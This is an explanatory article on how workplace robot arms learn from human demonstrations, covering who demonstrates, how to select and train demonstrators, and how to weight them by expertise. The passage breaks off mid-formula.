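# Whose demonstrations a workplace robot should learn from

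## How workplace robots learn from people, and why it matters who teaches

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a robot by example. A computer records people performing a task, and a learning algorithm turns many of these recordings into a policy, the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The main attraction, according to Chernova and Thomaz (2014) in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, is that people who know a job but cannot program can still teach it to a robot. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count ALVINN among the first successes of imitation learning. In this 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project, a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to drive a vehicle from input images.

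A demonstration is one recorded performance of a task, stored as a sequence of observations (camera images, joint angles) and actions (the movements that followed). The demonstrator is the person who produces it. In the hypothetical example used throughout, a company wants a robot arm to share the work in a factory cell where people sort parts into trays and fit some of them together. Ten workers each record 100 demonstrations, so the arm will learn from 1,000. The person at the company responsible for the arm has to decide how much to rely on each worker.

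### Recording a demonstration

The most direct way to teach a robot arm is to take hold of it and move it through the task, which roboticists call hand-guiding or kinesthetic teaching. The arm's joint sensors record the movement, so the recording contains only motions the arm can make. In the *See and Switch* (2026) user study of seven novices and one experienced participant, hand-guiding gave the shortest demonstrations on every task. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares hand-guiding with joystick and gesture control, measures effort by the length of a demonstration, because extra time usually comes from slow motion, hesitation and corrections.

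In remote operation, the demonstrator steers the robot from a distance with a joystick, headset or wearable frame. Sixth Tone's *Inside China's Robot Training Factory* shows a 4,000-square-metre site in Shanghai where young operators steer robots through thousands of everyday tasks. Chinese local governments have reportedly set up dozens of training centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026).

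Filming needs no robot. A worker wears a head-mounted camera while doing the usual job, and developers use the footage, which the industry calls egocentric data. According to the news site Rest of World, this appeals to developers because remote operation is slow and expensive, and a robot trained only in a training centre is badly prepared for the variety of real workplaces. But a film of a hand contains no robot actions, so someone has to infer them, and as Osa and colleagues point out, a motion that a person makes easily may be impossible for the robot. It is also uncertain whether film on this scale will produce capable robots. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World in 2026 that the idea was "just very unproven".

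### From recordings to a policy

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get from recordings to a policy, and *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) calls it the backbone of modern robot manipulation. It turns teaching into prediction. For each recorded moment, the algorithm feeds the observation to the policy, compares the policy's output with the action that the demonstrator took, and adjusts the policy to shrink the difference. For the 1,000 demonstrations from the cell, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

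$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}),\,a_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ are the observation and the action at moment $t$ of demonstration $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with adjustable numbers $\theta$. The function $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, for instance the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated movements. Demonstration $i$ has $T_i$ moments, and $N$ is the total number of moments across all demonstrations.

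The formula has no term for who was demonstrating, so a worker's influence is that worker's share of the $N$ moments. If all the recordings are equally long, each of the ten workers supplies 10% of the loss, whether that worker is the best teacher in the cell, was distracted, or wants the robot to fail.

If the recordings differ in length, the shares shift the wrong way, toward the slower workers. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained policies on a public set of demonstrations of simulated tasks, whose creators had graded the operators by experience. On a task of placing a square nut on a rod, the inexperienced operators took 1.93 times as long per demonstration as the experienced ones. The standard software draws training sequences from each demonstration in proportion to its length, so in a set with equal numbers of demonstrations from each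 group, the inexperienced operators supplied 66% of the training data. In the cell of ten, one worker slower than the other nine by the same factor would supply about 18% of the training data instead of 10%.

The formula also shows where a remedy can go. *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, a 2026 paper on learning from demonstrations of mixed quality, gives a weighted version, which in simplified notation is

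$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\,\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}),\,a_{i,t}\big)}{\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}}$$

If every weight $w_{i,t}$ is 1, this is the ordinary loss. A stretch of recording with a weight of 0 drops out. The algebra is easy, but reliable weights are hard to find. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) takes its weights from a second model that estimates how much each stretch advances the task, so fumbling counts for less.

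How one bad demonstrator in ten affects the robot depends on the type of policy. Suppose nine workers steer the gripper 10 cm to the left of a fixture and the tenth steers it 10 cm to the right. A policy that minimises squared error settles on the average, 8 cm to the left, which may be harmless or may clip the fixture. If the workers split five against five, the average is zero, and the gripper drives straight into the fixture. Many current policies, including the one Guo and colleagues used, avoid this by learning a spread of possible actions instead of one average. But a policy that reproduces the spread faithfully will also pick the tenth worker's action about one time in ten. If the robot makes five such choices in one attempt at the task, the chance of at least one bad pick is 41%, assuming the choices are independent. A wrong move then makes further errors more likely, because it puts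 the arm into positions that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy's predictions are poor.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function, a way of scoring outcomes, that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and then looks for actions that score well. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers used expert demonstrations to infer how to score each foothold, which let the robot plan its steps on different terrain. Inferring the goal can help when a demonstrator is clumsy but their intention is clear. It helps less when someone consistently pursues the wrong goal, because the algorithm will then infer that wrong goal.

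Many newer robots start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) presents these models as part of a shift from separate modules for perception, planning and control to single learned systems. A company can adapt such a model to its own site with its own demonstrations. The ten workers' recordings then add to a far larger body of data from people whom nobody at the cell has met.

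### Who demonstrates in 2026

Many of those people work in Indian factories. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands wear cameras on the job and that the footage is sold to companies developing robots for factories and warehouses. Diaa Hadid interviewed one of these workers, Shoba Kirubakaran, for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). Kirubakaran, 40, is a packer at a textile factory in Karur, where she works six days a week for 90 dollars a month, roughly 40 cents an hour. She had worn a camera three times, and learned from Hadid what it was for. People who film household chores for Objectways, a data company in the same town, earn more. Devadasan's *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (2026) reports about 250 rupees, or three dollars, an hour.

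China has both large filming programmes and specialised centres. Rest of World reports that the online retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of data over two years with the city of Suqian, and to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers. If these workers shared the hours equally, each would record for about 17 hours, hardly long enough to become good at it. In Guangdong province, two data suppliers told Rest of World that they work with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, where workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors. Some factory owners hesitate because they fear the equipment will slow the line.

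Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre that employs 40 trainers, whose average age is just over 20. Together they produce more than 20,000 pieces of usable data a day, which is over 500 per trainer, or about one a minute through an eight-hour shift. Staff review, clean and annotate the data before training. These trainers have far more practice at demonstrating than a factory worker with a borrowed camera, but someone just over 20 has probably not spent ten years on an assembly line. Much of the 2026 robot-training workforce has either practice at demonstrating or experience of the job, but not both.

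Demonstrators' views of the work vary with how they came to it. Hu (2026), in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, spoke to a former delivery rider who records more than 200 clips on a good day and considers it a good job for a small city, and to a mother of two who likes being able to earn while her children sleep. A woman in Shandong who films her housework for 20 yuan an hour told Rest of World that nobody had ever paid her to cook before. In the factories, by contrast, DW found many Indian workers afraid of surveillance, of losing their jobs and of having no legal protection. Kirubakaran told NPR, "I only know how to do this job." Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies how technology affects people, called making workers record themselves without explanation "exploitation of labor".

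Someone who expects the robot to take their job may have a motive to teach it badly, but none of these reports describes a worker who did. The resistance they describe is open, and the clearest example comes from South Korea. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor warned that not one robot could enter a worksite without its agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). On 15 July the union began a partial strike over the plan to put the humanoid robot Atlas on the production line, the company's first strike over a humanoid robot, according to Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*. *AI Robots Trained on Human Labor Raise Job Loss Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, covers Korean firms that train robots on workers'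 motions. It classifies the matter as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred.

The lack of reported sabotage offers little reassurance, because a deliberately poor demonstration can look exactly like a clumsy one, and a journalist on the factory floor could not tell them apart. Still, there are reasons to think sabotage is rare among the workers whom companies film. A packer with a camera on her head can teach bad packing only by packing badly, in full view of a supervisor. Kirubakaran could not have acted on a grievance about robots before she knew that a robot was involved, though such secrecy also prevents workers from trying to teach well. For people who produce hundreds of clips a day, haste seems a more likely problem than malice. The person responsible for the robot arm should plan for both, and should not treat a worker's worry about the job as evidence of bad faith.

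### The question of whom to imitate

Roboticists commonly divide imitation into the questions of what, how, when, and whom to imitate. The first two have received most of the attention. Osa and colleagues listed "Who should demonstrate?" among the basic design choices in 2018, and observed that many methods implicitly assume a single expert. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) made the same point and added that the assumption fails outside tightly controlled settings. The question of whom to imitate was neglected because the demonstrator in a laboratory was often the researcher who had built the robot, with no other candidates to choose from.

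There were exceptions, and *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) dates the first framework in which a learning agent decides whom to imitate to 2007. That framework relied on a side payment, the game theory term for a transfer that makes cooperation worthwhile for the other party. Nguyen and Oudeyer then built a robot that chose its own teachers, in work first published in 2012. Their premise in *Active choice of teachers, learning strategies and goals* (2018) is that a teacher can be good at some outcomes and poor at others, so one overall ranking of teachers is a mistake. Their robot arm held a fishing rod and could ask three demonstrators of differing expertise for help with throwing or placing. It tracked how much it improved after imitating each person on each kind of task, and went back to whoever had helped most. By the same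 reasoning, one worker in the cell could be the best source for sorting and another for assembly.

People constantly choose whom to learn from, and psychologists have studied the cues they use. Some cues suggest whether a person is knowledgeable, such as a record of accuracy, visible competence, confidence and the agreement of a third party. Even infants learn more readily from someone who has been right before. Other cues are social or emotional, such as age, status, familiarity and membership of the same group. Learners also compare what they see with what they already know, and are slower to accept a message that contradicts a strong expectation.

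A record of accuracy carries over well to robots as a reason to choose a demonstrator. Status and familiarity carry over badly, though many workplaces would probably use them by default, asking the senior person or the one the engineers get on with. Studies of human motor learning sometimes find that people benefit from watching an unskilled performer, or a mixture of skilled and unskilled ones, because they notice the errors and work out what to avoid. Behaviour cloning has no such step, so the policy learns to reproduce an error unless someone marks it or lowers its weight in training.

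### Four demonstrators who need different treatment

Suppose six of the ten workers record ordinary, sound demonstrations. The other four are a new hire, the fastest assembler in the cell, someone who uses a different method, and someone who wants the robot to fail. These four workers' recordings can look much alike, since each may differ from the majority's.

The new hire lacks skill. The recordings are slow, with pauses and second attempts, and the actions are harder to predict from the situation, but they are still useful. On the nut-and-rod task, Guo and colleagues found that about 62 demonstrations from inexperienced operators trained the robot as well as 40 from experienced ones when it had 25 seconds to finish. With 100 seconds, the ratio of inexperienced to experienced demonstrations fell from 1.55 to 1.11, because most of the difference had come from the robot finishing late. On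 a second task, moving a can between bins, the ratio was still 1.61 at 100 seconds. The value of a novice's recordings therefore depends on the task and on how much the company minds a slow robot. Giving this worker practice, or giving the recordings a lower weight in the loss, is better than excluding them.

The fastest assembler can be a poor teacher, which is hard to notice because every recording ends with a correctly fitted part. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) show in *Training Humans to Teach Robots* that doing a task well and teaching it well are separate skills. An expert may feel a part click into place, but a robot with only a camera cannot. More practice at assembly would not help such an expert, who needs instruction in how to demonstrate. That instruction should be judged by whether the trained robot succeeds.

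The third worker's demonstrations are fine on their own. This person sorts the large parts first while colleagues start with the small ones, and either order works. The problem arises when the company pools the recordings. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) notes that combining demonstrators, or mixing strategies, can make the data harder to learn from even when every demonstration succeeds. Guo and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. A set drawn half from experienced and half from inexperienced operators needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted from the value of each group separately. Pooling hurt even when all the operators were experienced: with 40 demonstrations on the nut task, policies trained on one operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on two together. A difference in method is an obvious possible cause, but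 the experiment does not establish it.

The company could settle on one order of work, or choose a type of policy that can learn both. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) observes that a strategy that works in skilled hands can be inefficient or brittle for a robot, so the company should test the methods on the arm before deciding. It should avoid false rejection, which means discarding or down-weighting a sound demonstration from an honest person. A filter that removes whatever looks unusual will wrongly reject this worker's demonstrations first.

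The last worker is poisoning the data, corrupting it on purpose so that the trained robot misbehaves. Crude poisoning looks like incompetence, and the same low weight would limit its effect. A careful saboteur can record demonstrations that look excellent, and can even plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal appears. Training in how to teach would make such a person more effective, and a long record of good work may be part of the plan. The company therefore needs evidence that this worker does not control. One source is a trusted reference set, a small number of demonstrations that someone accountable has checked and that the company can use to judge the other recordings.

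## Choosing and training the people who demonstrate

Before recording any training data, the company has to decide which of the ten workers will demonstrate for the robot. It could choose by seniority, by speed at the job, or by whether each demonstration ends with the part in the right place. These checks take almost no effort. Training a policy on one person's demonstrations alone and counting how often the robot succeeds takes more work, but it measures teaching skill directly. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the easier checks can miss most of that skill.

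### Successful demonstrations that teach badly

Sun and colleagues at King's College London used a simulation to test whether a demonstration only needs to complete the task. They scripted demonstrations of two tasks, grasping an object and inserting a peg, and every demonstration succeeded without a collision. In the consistent condition, the simulated arm kept a similar path, contact angle and pace each time. In each of the other conditions, one of these varied while the other two stayed fixed. For each task and condition, the researchers generated four sets of 30 demonstrations, trained a policy on each set, and ran each policy ten times.

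| What varied between demonstrations | Robot success, grasping | Robot success, peg insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Contact angle | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Variation lowered performance by 70 percentage points on average, probably because 30 examples are too few to cover it. If the arm approaches from a different side each time, the demonstrations include each approach only once or twice, and similar views are paired with different movements. The scripts may have varied more than a careful person would, so the 70-point drop is not a forecast for a factory. A supervisor who checked only whether the demonstrations succeeded would have rated all these sets as equally good.

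Measuring the consistency of recordings can mislead a company that doesn't also test a robot trained on them. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it would have. Eighteen novices remotely operated a simulated five-fingered hand to put a mug in a box. Six saw the hand's real shape, six saw it as a set of highlighted points, and six saw the points with only the thumb and index finger highlighted. By the usual checks, the thumb-and-index group did best. It succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, against 352 and 320 for the other groups, and its movements were the most consistent on four of five measures.

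The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. The thumb-and-index group's demonstrations gave the worst result of the three, 46.3% success within 20 seconds, when the policy's input was a cloud of 3D points representing the scene. They gave the best result, 57.3%, when the input was a few key points on the hand and the mug, though the lead was only one percentage point. These rankings are uncertain because each group had only six people, and the two policies also differed in their internal design. But if the ranking can change with the learning system, the company should test its workers with the kind of policy it intends to use.

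A low score may also come from the equipment. In *Hand2Robot*, Akash, Nag and colleagues (2026) asked three adults who were not roboticists to demonstrate putting a cube in a bowl. Each recorded 20 demonstrations with a desktop controller, 20 with a virtual-reality headset and its controllers, and 20 with their own hands while wearing a phone on a headband. Policies trained on the hand demonstrations succeeded in 86.7% of rollouts, against 45.6% for the desktop controller and 12.2% for the headset. Results varied widely from person to person with the controllers, but the three people's hand demonstrations were about equally good. Everyone used their hands last, after 40 demonstrations of practice, which favours that method. Even so, the gap is large enough that a company should try another interface before it rejects a worker.

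### Training people to teach

In the second part of their study, Sun and colleagues tested whether novices can learn to give the consistent demonstrations that had worked in simulation. They recruited 20 people with no knowledge of robotics and randomly split them into two groups of ten. Participants wore a headset and moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips lined up with a virtual gripper. Each participant first recorded 30 demonstrations of lifting a prism and 30 of lifting a cube.

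One group then practised on the prism with three visual cues. A tube in the air marked the path and turned red when the hand strayed outside it. Coloured markers showed where to grip and at what angle, and a bar turned red when the movement was too fast. The group completed three rounds of 30 practice demonstrations. The other group did the same practice without cues.

The researchers then switched the cues off, and everyone recorded new demonstrations. The team replayed each one on the physical arm to confirm that it completed the task. They trained a separate policy for every participant and task, and ran each policy ten times on the arm. About two months later, all 20 participants returned and recorded demonstrations of new tasks without a refresher. Another ten novices did the same amount of practice with ARCap, an existing system that gives live warnings, and kept the warnings on while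 they recorded.

| Robot's task | Taught by people trained with cues | Taught by people who practised without cues | Taught by people with live warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prism, before practice | 14% | 17% | – |
| Prism, after practice | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Cube, before practice | 22% | 22% | – |
| Cube, after practice | 91% | 25% | 27% |
| Two objects into a bowl, in order | 55% | 0% | 0% |
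| Two months later: reaching past an obstacle | 48.5% | 24.5% | – |
| Two months later: five kinds of fruit | 84.6% | 45.6% | – |

After practice, the robots taught by the trained group outperformed those taught by the untrained group by an average of 63 points across the two blocks, and by 55 points on the longer task. On both blocks, every trained participant improved more than every untrained one. The trained group had never practised with cues on the cube, so what they learned was not specific to the prism.

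The middle column may be the most useful for a workplace, because it shows that ninety practice demonstrations without guidance made almost no difference. A company that only gives its workers more time on the equipment may therefore gain nothing. People who practise without seeing how well the robot learns cannot know what to change. The trained group became more consistent. The grip angle in any two of a participant's prism demonstrations differed by about 19 degrees on average before training and about 4 degrees afterwards.

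Two months later, the trained group still led, by 24 points on the obstacle task and 39 points on the fruit task. These gaps don't measure how much skill had faded, because the tasks were new and differed in difficulty. The untrained group, for example, did far better with fruit than it had with blocks. The obstacle task allowed two routes, and participants recorded 30 demonstrations of each. The trained group's robots went left 42.5% of the time and right 57.5%, so training people to be consistent had not limited the robots to one route.

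The comparison with live warnings is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. ARCap warns about the camera view, speed, collisions and positions the arm cannot reach, but it does not show a target path or grip. The two groups therefore differed in both what information they received and when they received it, and the result cannot show which difference mattered. A fairer test would leave the tube, markers and bar on during recording.

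The study has other limits. Experts chose the path, grip and speed that participants learned, and the researchers tested only one type of policy on one arm, with still objects on a table. They chose 30 demonstrations because that was the smallest number that reliably gave good results, and the advantage of training might shrink if everyone recorded 300. All the participants were beginners, whereas the fastest assembler in the cell has years of habits to overcome and might respond less well than they did to a tube shown in a headset.

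The same group had already trained people to teach in another way. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 novices rated a robot arm's movements on a slider, and the arm learned from eight ratings. Half of them practised with a second slider that showed the ideal rating. On the skill they had practised, the robot's error fell by 89%. On a skill they had not practised, their ratings came 64% closer to the ideal and the robot's error fell by 70%, but the drop in error was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Better ratings did not reliably reduce the robot's error, which is another reason to judge teaching by how well the robot performs.

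### Letting the robot choose whom to ask, and when

An admission test scores each worker at one point in time. A robot that goes on learning could instead keep track of whose help is working. Nguyen and Oudeyer tested this with three simulated teachers in *Active choice of teachers, learning strategies and goals*. The robot was a simulated arm with one joint that had to throw a ball to chosen distances and heights, or place it at chosen angles. In their earlier experiment with a fishing rod, the robot waited for a teacher to offer help.

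The learning system had seven options. It could practise alone, copy the movements of any of the three teachers, or watch a teacher's result and find its own way to reproduce it. For each option it measured progress: how close it came to a goal before and after a short period of learning. It then calculated an interest value, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{interest}_R(\sigma)=\frac{1}{\kappa(\sigma)}\cdot\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{\delta}\text{progress}_j$$

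Here $\sigma$ is the option, $R$ is a group of similar goals, and the sum covers the last $\delta$ attempts at goals in $R$ using $\sigma$. The cost $\kappa(\sigma)$ accounts for teachers' limited time. Nguyen and Oudeyer set it to 2 for every kind of help from a teacher and 1 for practising alone.

In 95% of cases, the system picked an option and a group of goals with a probability proportional to how far their interest exceeded the lowest value. In the other 5% it chose at random, so every teacher still had a chance of being chosen. Suppose that on assembly goals, help from worker A has recently brought 6 units of progress per attempt, help from worker B 2 units, and practice alone 2 units. After dividing by cost, the interest values are 3, 1 and 2. Subtracting the lowest leaves 2, 0 and 1, so in its non-random choices the robot would ask A two-thirds of the time and practise alone one-third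 of the time. It would ask B only when choosing at random.

In the experiment, the first teacher was good at throwing and the second at placing. The third was as good at placing as the second, but the robot misread part of the third teacher's movements. After 8,000 attempts, the system that chose among all seven options had a lower error than systems restricted to one. It seldom requested placing demonstrations from the throwing expert, and it rarely copied the third teacher's movements. But it reproduced the third teacher's results as often as the second's, because the misreading affected only the movements. A company that dropped the third teacher after seeing the failed copies would have lost a useful source.

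The experiments were all simulated and used stored demonstrations instead of live people, and the paper calls for tests with physical robots and everyday users. Thousands of attempts would also be a lot for a robot arm on a factory floor. A company can, however, immediately start scoring workers separately on sorting and assembly, and occasionally try the lower-scoring ones again.

The older question is when the robot should ask for a demonstration. In *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, Chernova (2009) let the robot decide. Before each action, the robot checks how confident its policy is in the choice and how far the present situation is from the nearest demonstrated one. If the confidence is too low or the distance too great, the robot stops and asks. Chernova set the distance limit at three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrated situations,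 and the confidence limit at the policy's average confidence when it was wrong on examples held back from training.

Chernova tested the method in a driving simulation, where the car had to change lanes to get past slower traffic. Each demonstration was a single choice of action. When the teacher decided what to demonstrate, training took 1,300 choices, and the car still spent 2.7% of the time in contact with other vehicles. When the car requested demonstrations, training took 504 choices, and contact fell to 1.9% of the time. The remaining collisions happened because the policy was confident in some wrong actions, so the car never requested demonstrations for them. When the teacher could also correct mistakes after they happened, training took 703 choices in total, and the collisions stopped.

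At the sorting cell, this approach could spare the workers many redundant recordings, provided the arm can pause safely. It was designed for a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, so a policy that outputs continuous movements would need another measure of confidence. Disagreement between demonstrators would also trigger requests for demonstrations. If one worker starts with the large parts and another with the small ones, the policy's confidence at the first pick stays low, and the arm keeps requesting demonstrations even though either choice is correct. Chernova addressed this by explicitly storing both actions as acceptable options.

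### One demonstrator or several

To reduce disagreement among the 1,000 demonstrations, the company could have its best teacher record them all. Two results favor this approach. Guo and colleagues found that two experienced operators taught a policy less well together than one did alone. In the King's College simulation, variation between successful demonstrations caused most of the harm.

More recent work suggests that the right amount of variety depends on the learner. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measured how much the shape of the arm's path varies across a set of demonstrations. They shift, rotate and rescale the paths so that only shape remains, and then calculate

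$$H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along one independent direction of shape, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of such directions. $d_{\text{eff}}$ rises when there are more kinds of path and when the paths lie further apart. On a simulated block-stacking task, near-straight descents had a $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 2.90. Wide detours from every side had 3.67, but equally wide detours all from one side had only 3.00. One worker with an odd but regular habit therefore adds little variety compared with ten workers who each have a different habit.

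As the demonstrations became more varied, the robot's success first rose and then fell. A little variety made the policy more robust, but too much kept the robot from moving in one consistent way. The best amount of variety was lower when the policy had more data or an easier task. For a pretrained vision-language-action model, extra variety only reduced success. A company adapting such a model to its own site therefore has more reason to use demonstrations in a single style than one training a policy from scratch.

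Variety in the situations demonstrated can help a robot learn. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) compared ways of choosing a tenth of a large robot dataset for pretraining. A sample drawn from every task led to an average score of 0.46 out of 1 on four real-robot tasks. A sample restricted to the most relevant tasks led to 0.36, even though it contained more examples of the skills the tests required. Differences between demonstrators, however, can be pure noise. Many policies predict a fixed length of future movement, so two people who follow the same path at different speeds give the policy two different movements to predict from the same view.

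The paper's remedy is a second model that predicts the usual speed at each point in the task and stretches or compresses each recorded movement to match. The speed has to vary within a task because a plug must be inserted slowly but can be carried faster.

The company can get most of its coverage by varying the trays, the lighting and the positions of the parts, whoever demonstrates. Extra demonstrators can share the recording across shifts, and each can teach the task they teach best. They also limit the damage any one person can do, because the whole policy gets worse if the only demonstrator has a bad week or a grudge.

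Several people can also learn to teach in one style. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) starts from an existing policy, measures how well a new person's demonstrations fit it, and prompts that person to adjust. Five demonstrations collected this way raised the policy's success by up to 25 points. The weakness is that if whoever taught the first policy had a poor method, every later demonstrator learns to match it.

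Another objection concerns fairness. Da Silva (2009), in *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators*, imagines two parents teaching a robot to drive their children to school. One drives aggressively and the other timidly, and neither style is better in every situation. Da Silva argues that choosing one parent as the teacher is unfair because there is no basis for ranking one above the other. The robot is also taking over a task that both parents used to do, so each should see some trace of their own style in its driving.

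Da Silva proposes pooling the demonstrations, letting the robot perform, and having every demonstrator criticise the result. Demonstrators gain influence over later rounds if their criticism leads to fewer crashes or a shorter trip, with neither getting worse, and lose influence if it makes things worse. This is an early form of trust score. Da Silva reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether people would criticise honestly under this scheme.

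The argument for including everyone is strong where workers' preferences differ, but weak where the difference is in how well the robot learns from them. If one worker's demonstrations make the arm drop parts, leaving them out wrongs nobody. But the order in which the arm clears a tray may decide which colleague has to wait, so everyone who works beside it has a stake in that order. They don't all need to record demonstrations to have a say, because the ten could agree on the order first and then leave the recording to those who teach best.

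### A procedure for the ten workers

Suppose each worker's 100 demonstrations are split evenly between sorting and assembly. The company first has to find out which style of demonstration works best for its own arm. An engineer records 30 demonstrations of each task in each of four styles, such as two paths and two grips. The company trains a policy on each set and teaches workers the style that produces the best robot. That robot's success rate also serves as the benchmark for the threshold. If even the best style fails, either 30 demonstrations are too few or something is wrong with the equipment.

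Each worker gets time to learn the interface. Akash and colleagues allowed 15 minutes. Yamaguchi and colleagues required at least ten minutes of practice and 20 successful attempts, which one of their 19 recruits had not managed after 45 minutes. The worker then records a trial set of 30 demonstrations per task. The company trains one policy per worker and task, 20 in all, and runs each policy once from each of the same 20 starting layouts. Whoever scores the rollouts should not know which worker's policy is running.

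The company should set a separate threshold for each task before the first rollout. In the King's College study, untrained people's robots succeeded with bananas 60% of the time, while trained people's robots succeeded at the two-object task 55% of the time. A 60% threshold for both tasks would have passed the untrained group and failed the trained one. Three quarters of the benchmark is a reasonable starting point, so if the engineer's best policy succeeds in 16 of 20 rollouts, a worker passes if their policy succeeds in at least 12. Twenty rollouts give only a rough estimate, so the company should run more before deciding on anyone who scores within two or three of the threshold.

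A worker who falls below the threshold first tries a different interface, if there is one. The worker then practices in three rounds of 30 demonstrations with visible targets for path, grip and speed, and completes a new trial set without the targets. Someone who still falls short on assembly can keep demonstrating sorting. The test doesn't measure how well someone does the job, so the company should keep the result out of performance reviews. Otherwise, workers will have good reason to refuse the test.

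The last check is whether the workers' demonstrations conflict when pooled, which can happen even if every worker passes alone. For each task, the company trains one more policy on 30 demonstrations, three from each worker, and compares it with the best single worker's policy, which was also trained on 30. If the pooled policy does much worse, the workers need to agree on a method before they record the rest.

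The cost depends on how long each attempt takes. The table is based on an assumed one minute per demonstration or rollout, including the time to put the parts back, and four workers who each need guided practice on one task.

| Step | Calculation | Robot hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the style to teach | 4 styles × 2 tasks × (30 demonstrations + 20 rollouts) | 6.7 |
| Learning the interface | 10 workers × 15 minutes | 2.5 |
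| Testing each worker | 10 workers × 2 tasks × 20 rollouts | 6.7 |
| Guided practice and retest | 4 workers × (90 practice + 30 new demonstrations + 20 rollouts) | 9.3 |
| Testing the mixture | 2 tasks × 20 rollouts | 0.7 |

The total is about 26 hours of robot time, on top of the 17 hours that recording 1,000 demonstrations would take anyway. The trial sets add no time, because those that pass count towards each worker's 100. Guided practice takes the most time, but it would hardly use the robot arm if the workers practised by hand with a headset, as the participants at King's College did. If the first three or four workers all fail, the company should train everyone before testing anyone else. Training the 34 extra policies (8 for the styles, 20 for the workers, 4 for the retests and 2 for the mixture) takes computing time but no robot time.

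This procedure is fair to workers with unusual methods because it compares each policy with a benchmark rather than with the majority. It also gives a new hire the same chance as the fastest assembler to show that a robot can learn from them. But it offers little protection against a worker who wants the robot to fail. That worker can teach well in the 60 trial demonstrations and badly in the 40 that follow. They could also plant a backdoor, which would not show up in rollouts where its trigger never appears.

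## Estimating each demonstrator's skill from mixed recordings

A company can't always test people before they record. Suppose the ten workers made their 1,000 demonstrations last year without anyone checking their teaching, and each file is labeled with the worker's name but not its quality. The company could still train a separate policy on each worker's recordings and count the robot's successes, but that takes robot time and is impractical when thousands of people have each supplied a few minutes. Several methods use only the recordings. They compare different people's actions to produce an expertise estimate for each person, which is a number for how often that person acts as a good policy would.

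### Early reliability weights

Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009), in *Automatic weight learning for multiple data sources when learning from demonstration*, proposed an algorithm for learning from several teachers when most robots learned from only one. It treats each teacher as a separate data source and learns a weight for each from its observed reliability. In a simulated robot task, the sources differed in reliability, and the learned weights improved the policy.

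In *Demonstration, Tactile Correction and Multiple Training Data Sources for Robot Motion Control*, Argall, Sauser and Billard note that measuring a source's reliability requires a way to evaluate the source, such as the reward the robot collects or credit from a human teacher. They define a source as a combination of teacher, control technique and task, so a worker who guides the arm by hand for sorting and uses a joystick for assembly would have two ratings.

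*Robust Learning from Demonstration Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes and Sparse-Constrained Optimization*, by Choi, Lee and Oh, rates individual data points without an outside evaluation. The algorithm gives each point a reliability between 0 and 1, searching for the values that make the whole dataset most probable under a smooth statistical model called a Gaussian process. Because there are as many unknown reliabilities as data points, the search needs another constraint, so Choi and colleagues assume that bad points are rare. When they removed that constraint, the model smoothed away real detail. The assumption suits a work cell where one worker in ten is careless, but not a site where most of the staff are new.

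### A mixture of good and random action

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use one more piece of information, the name on each recording. Their method, ILEED, assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same good policy and sometimes acts at random instead. If $K$ actions are available in situation $s$, the probability that worker $i$ takes action $a$ is

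$$P_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{K}$$

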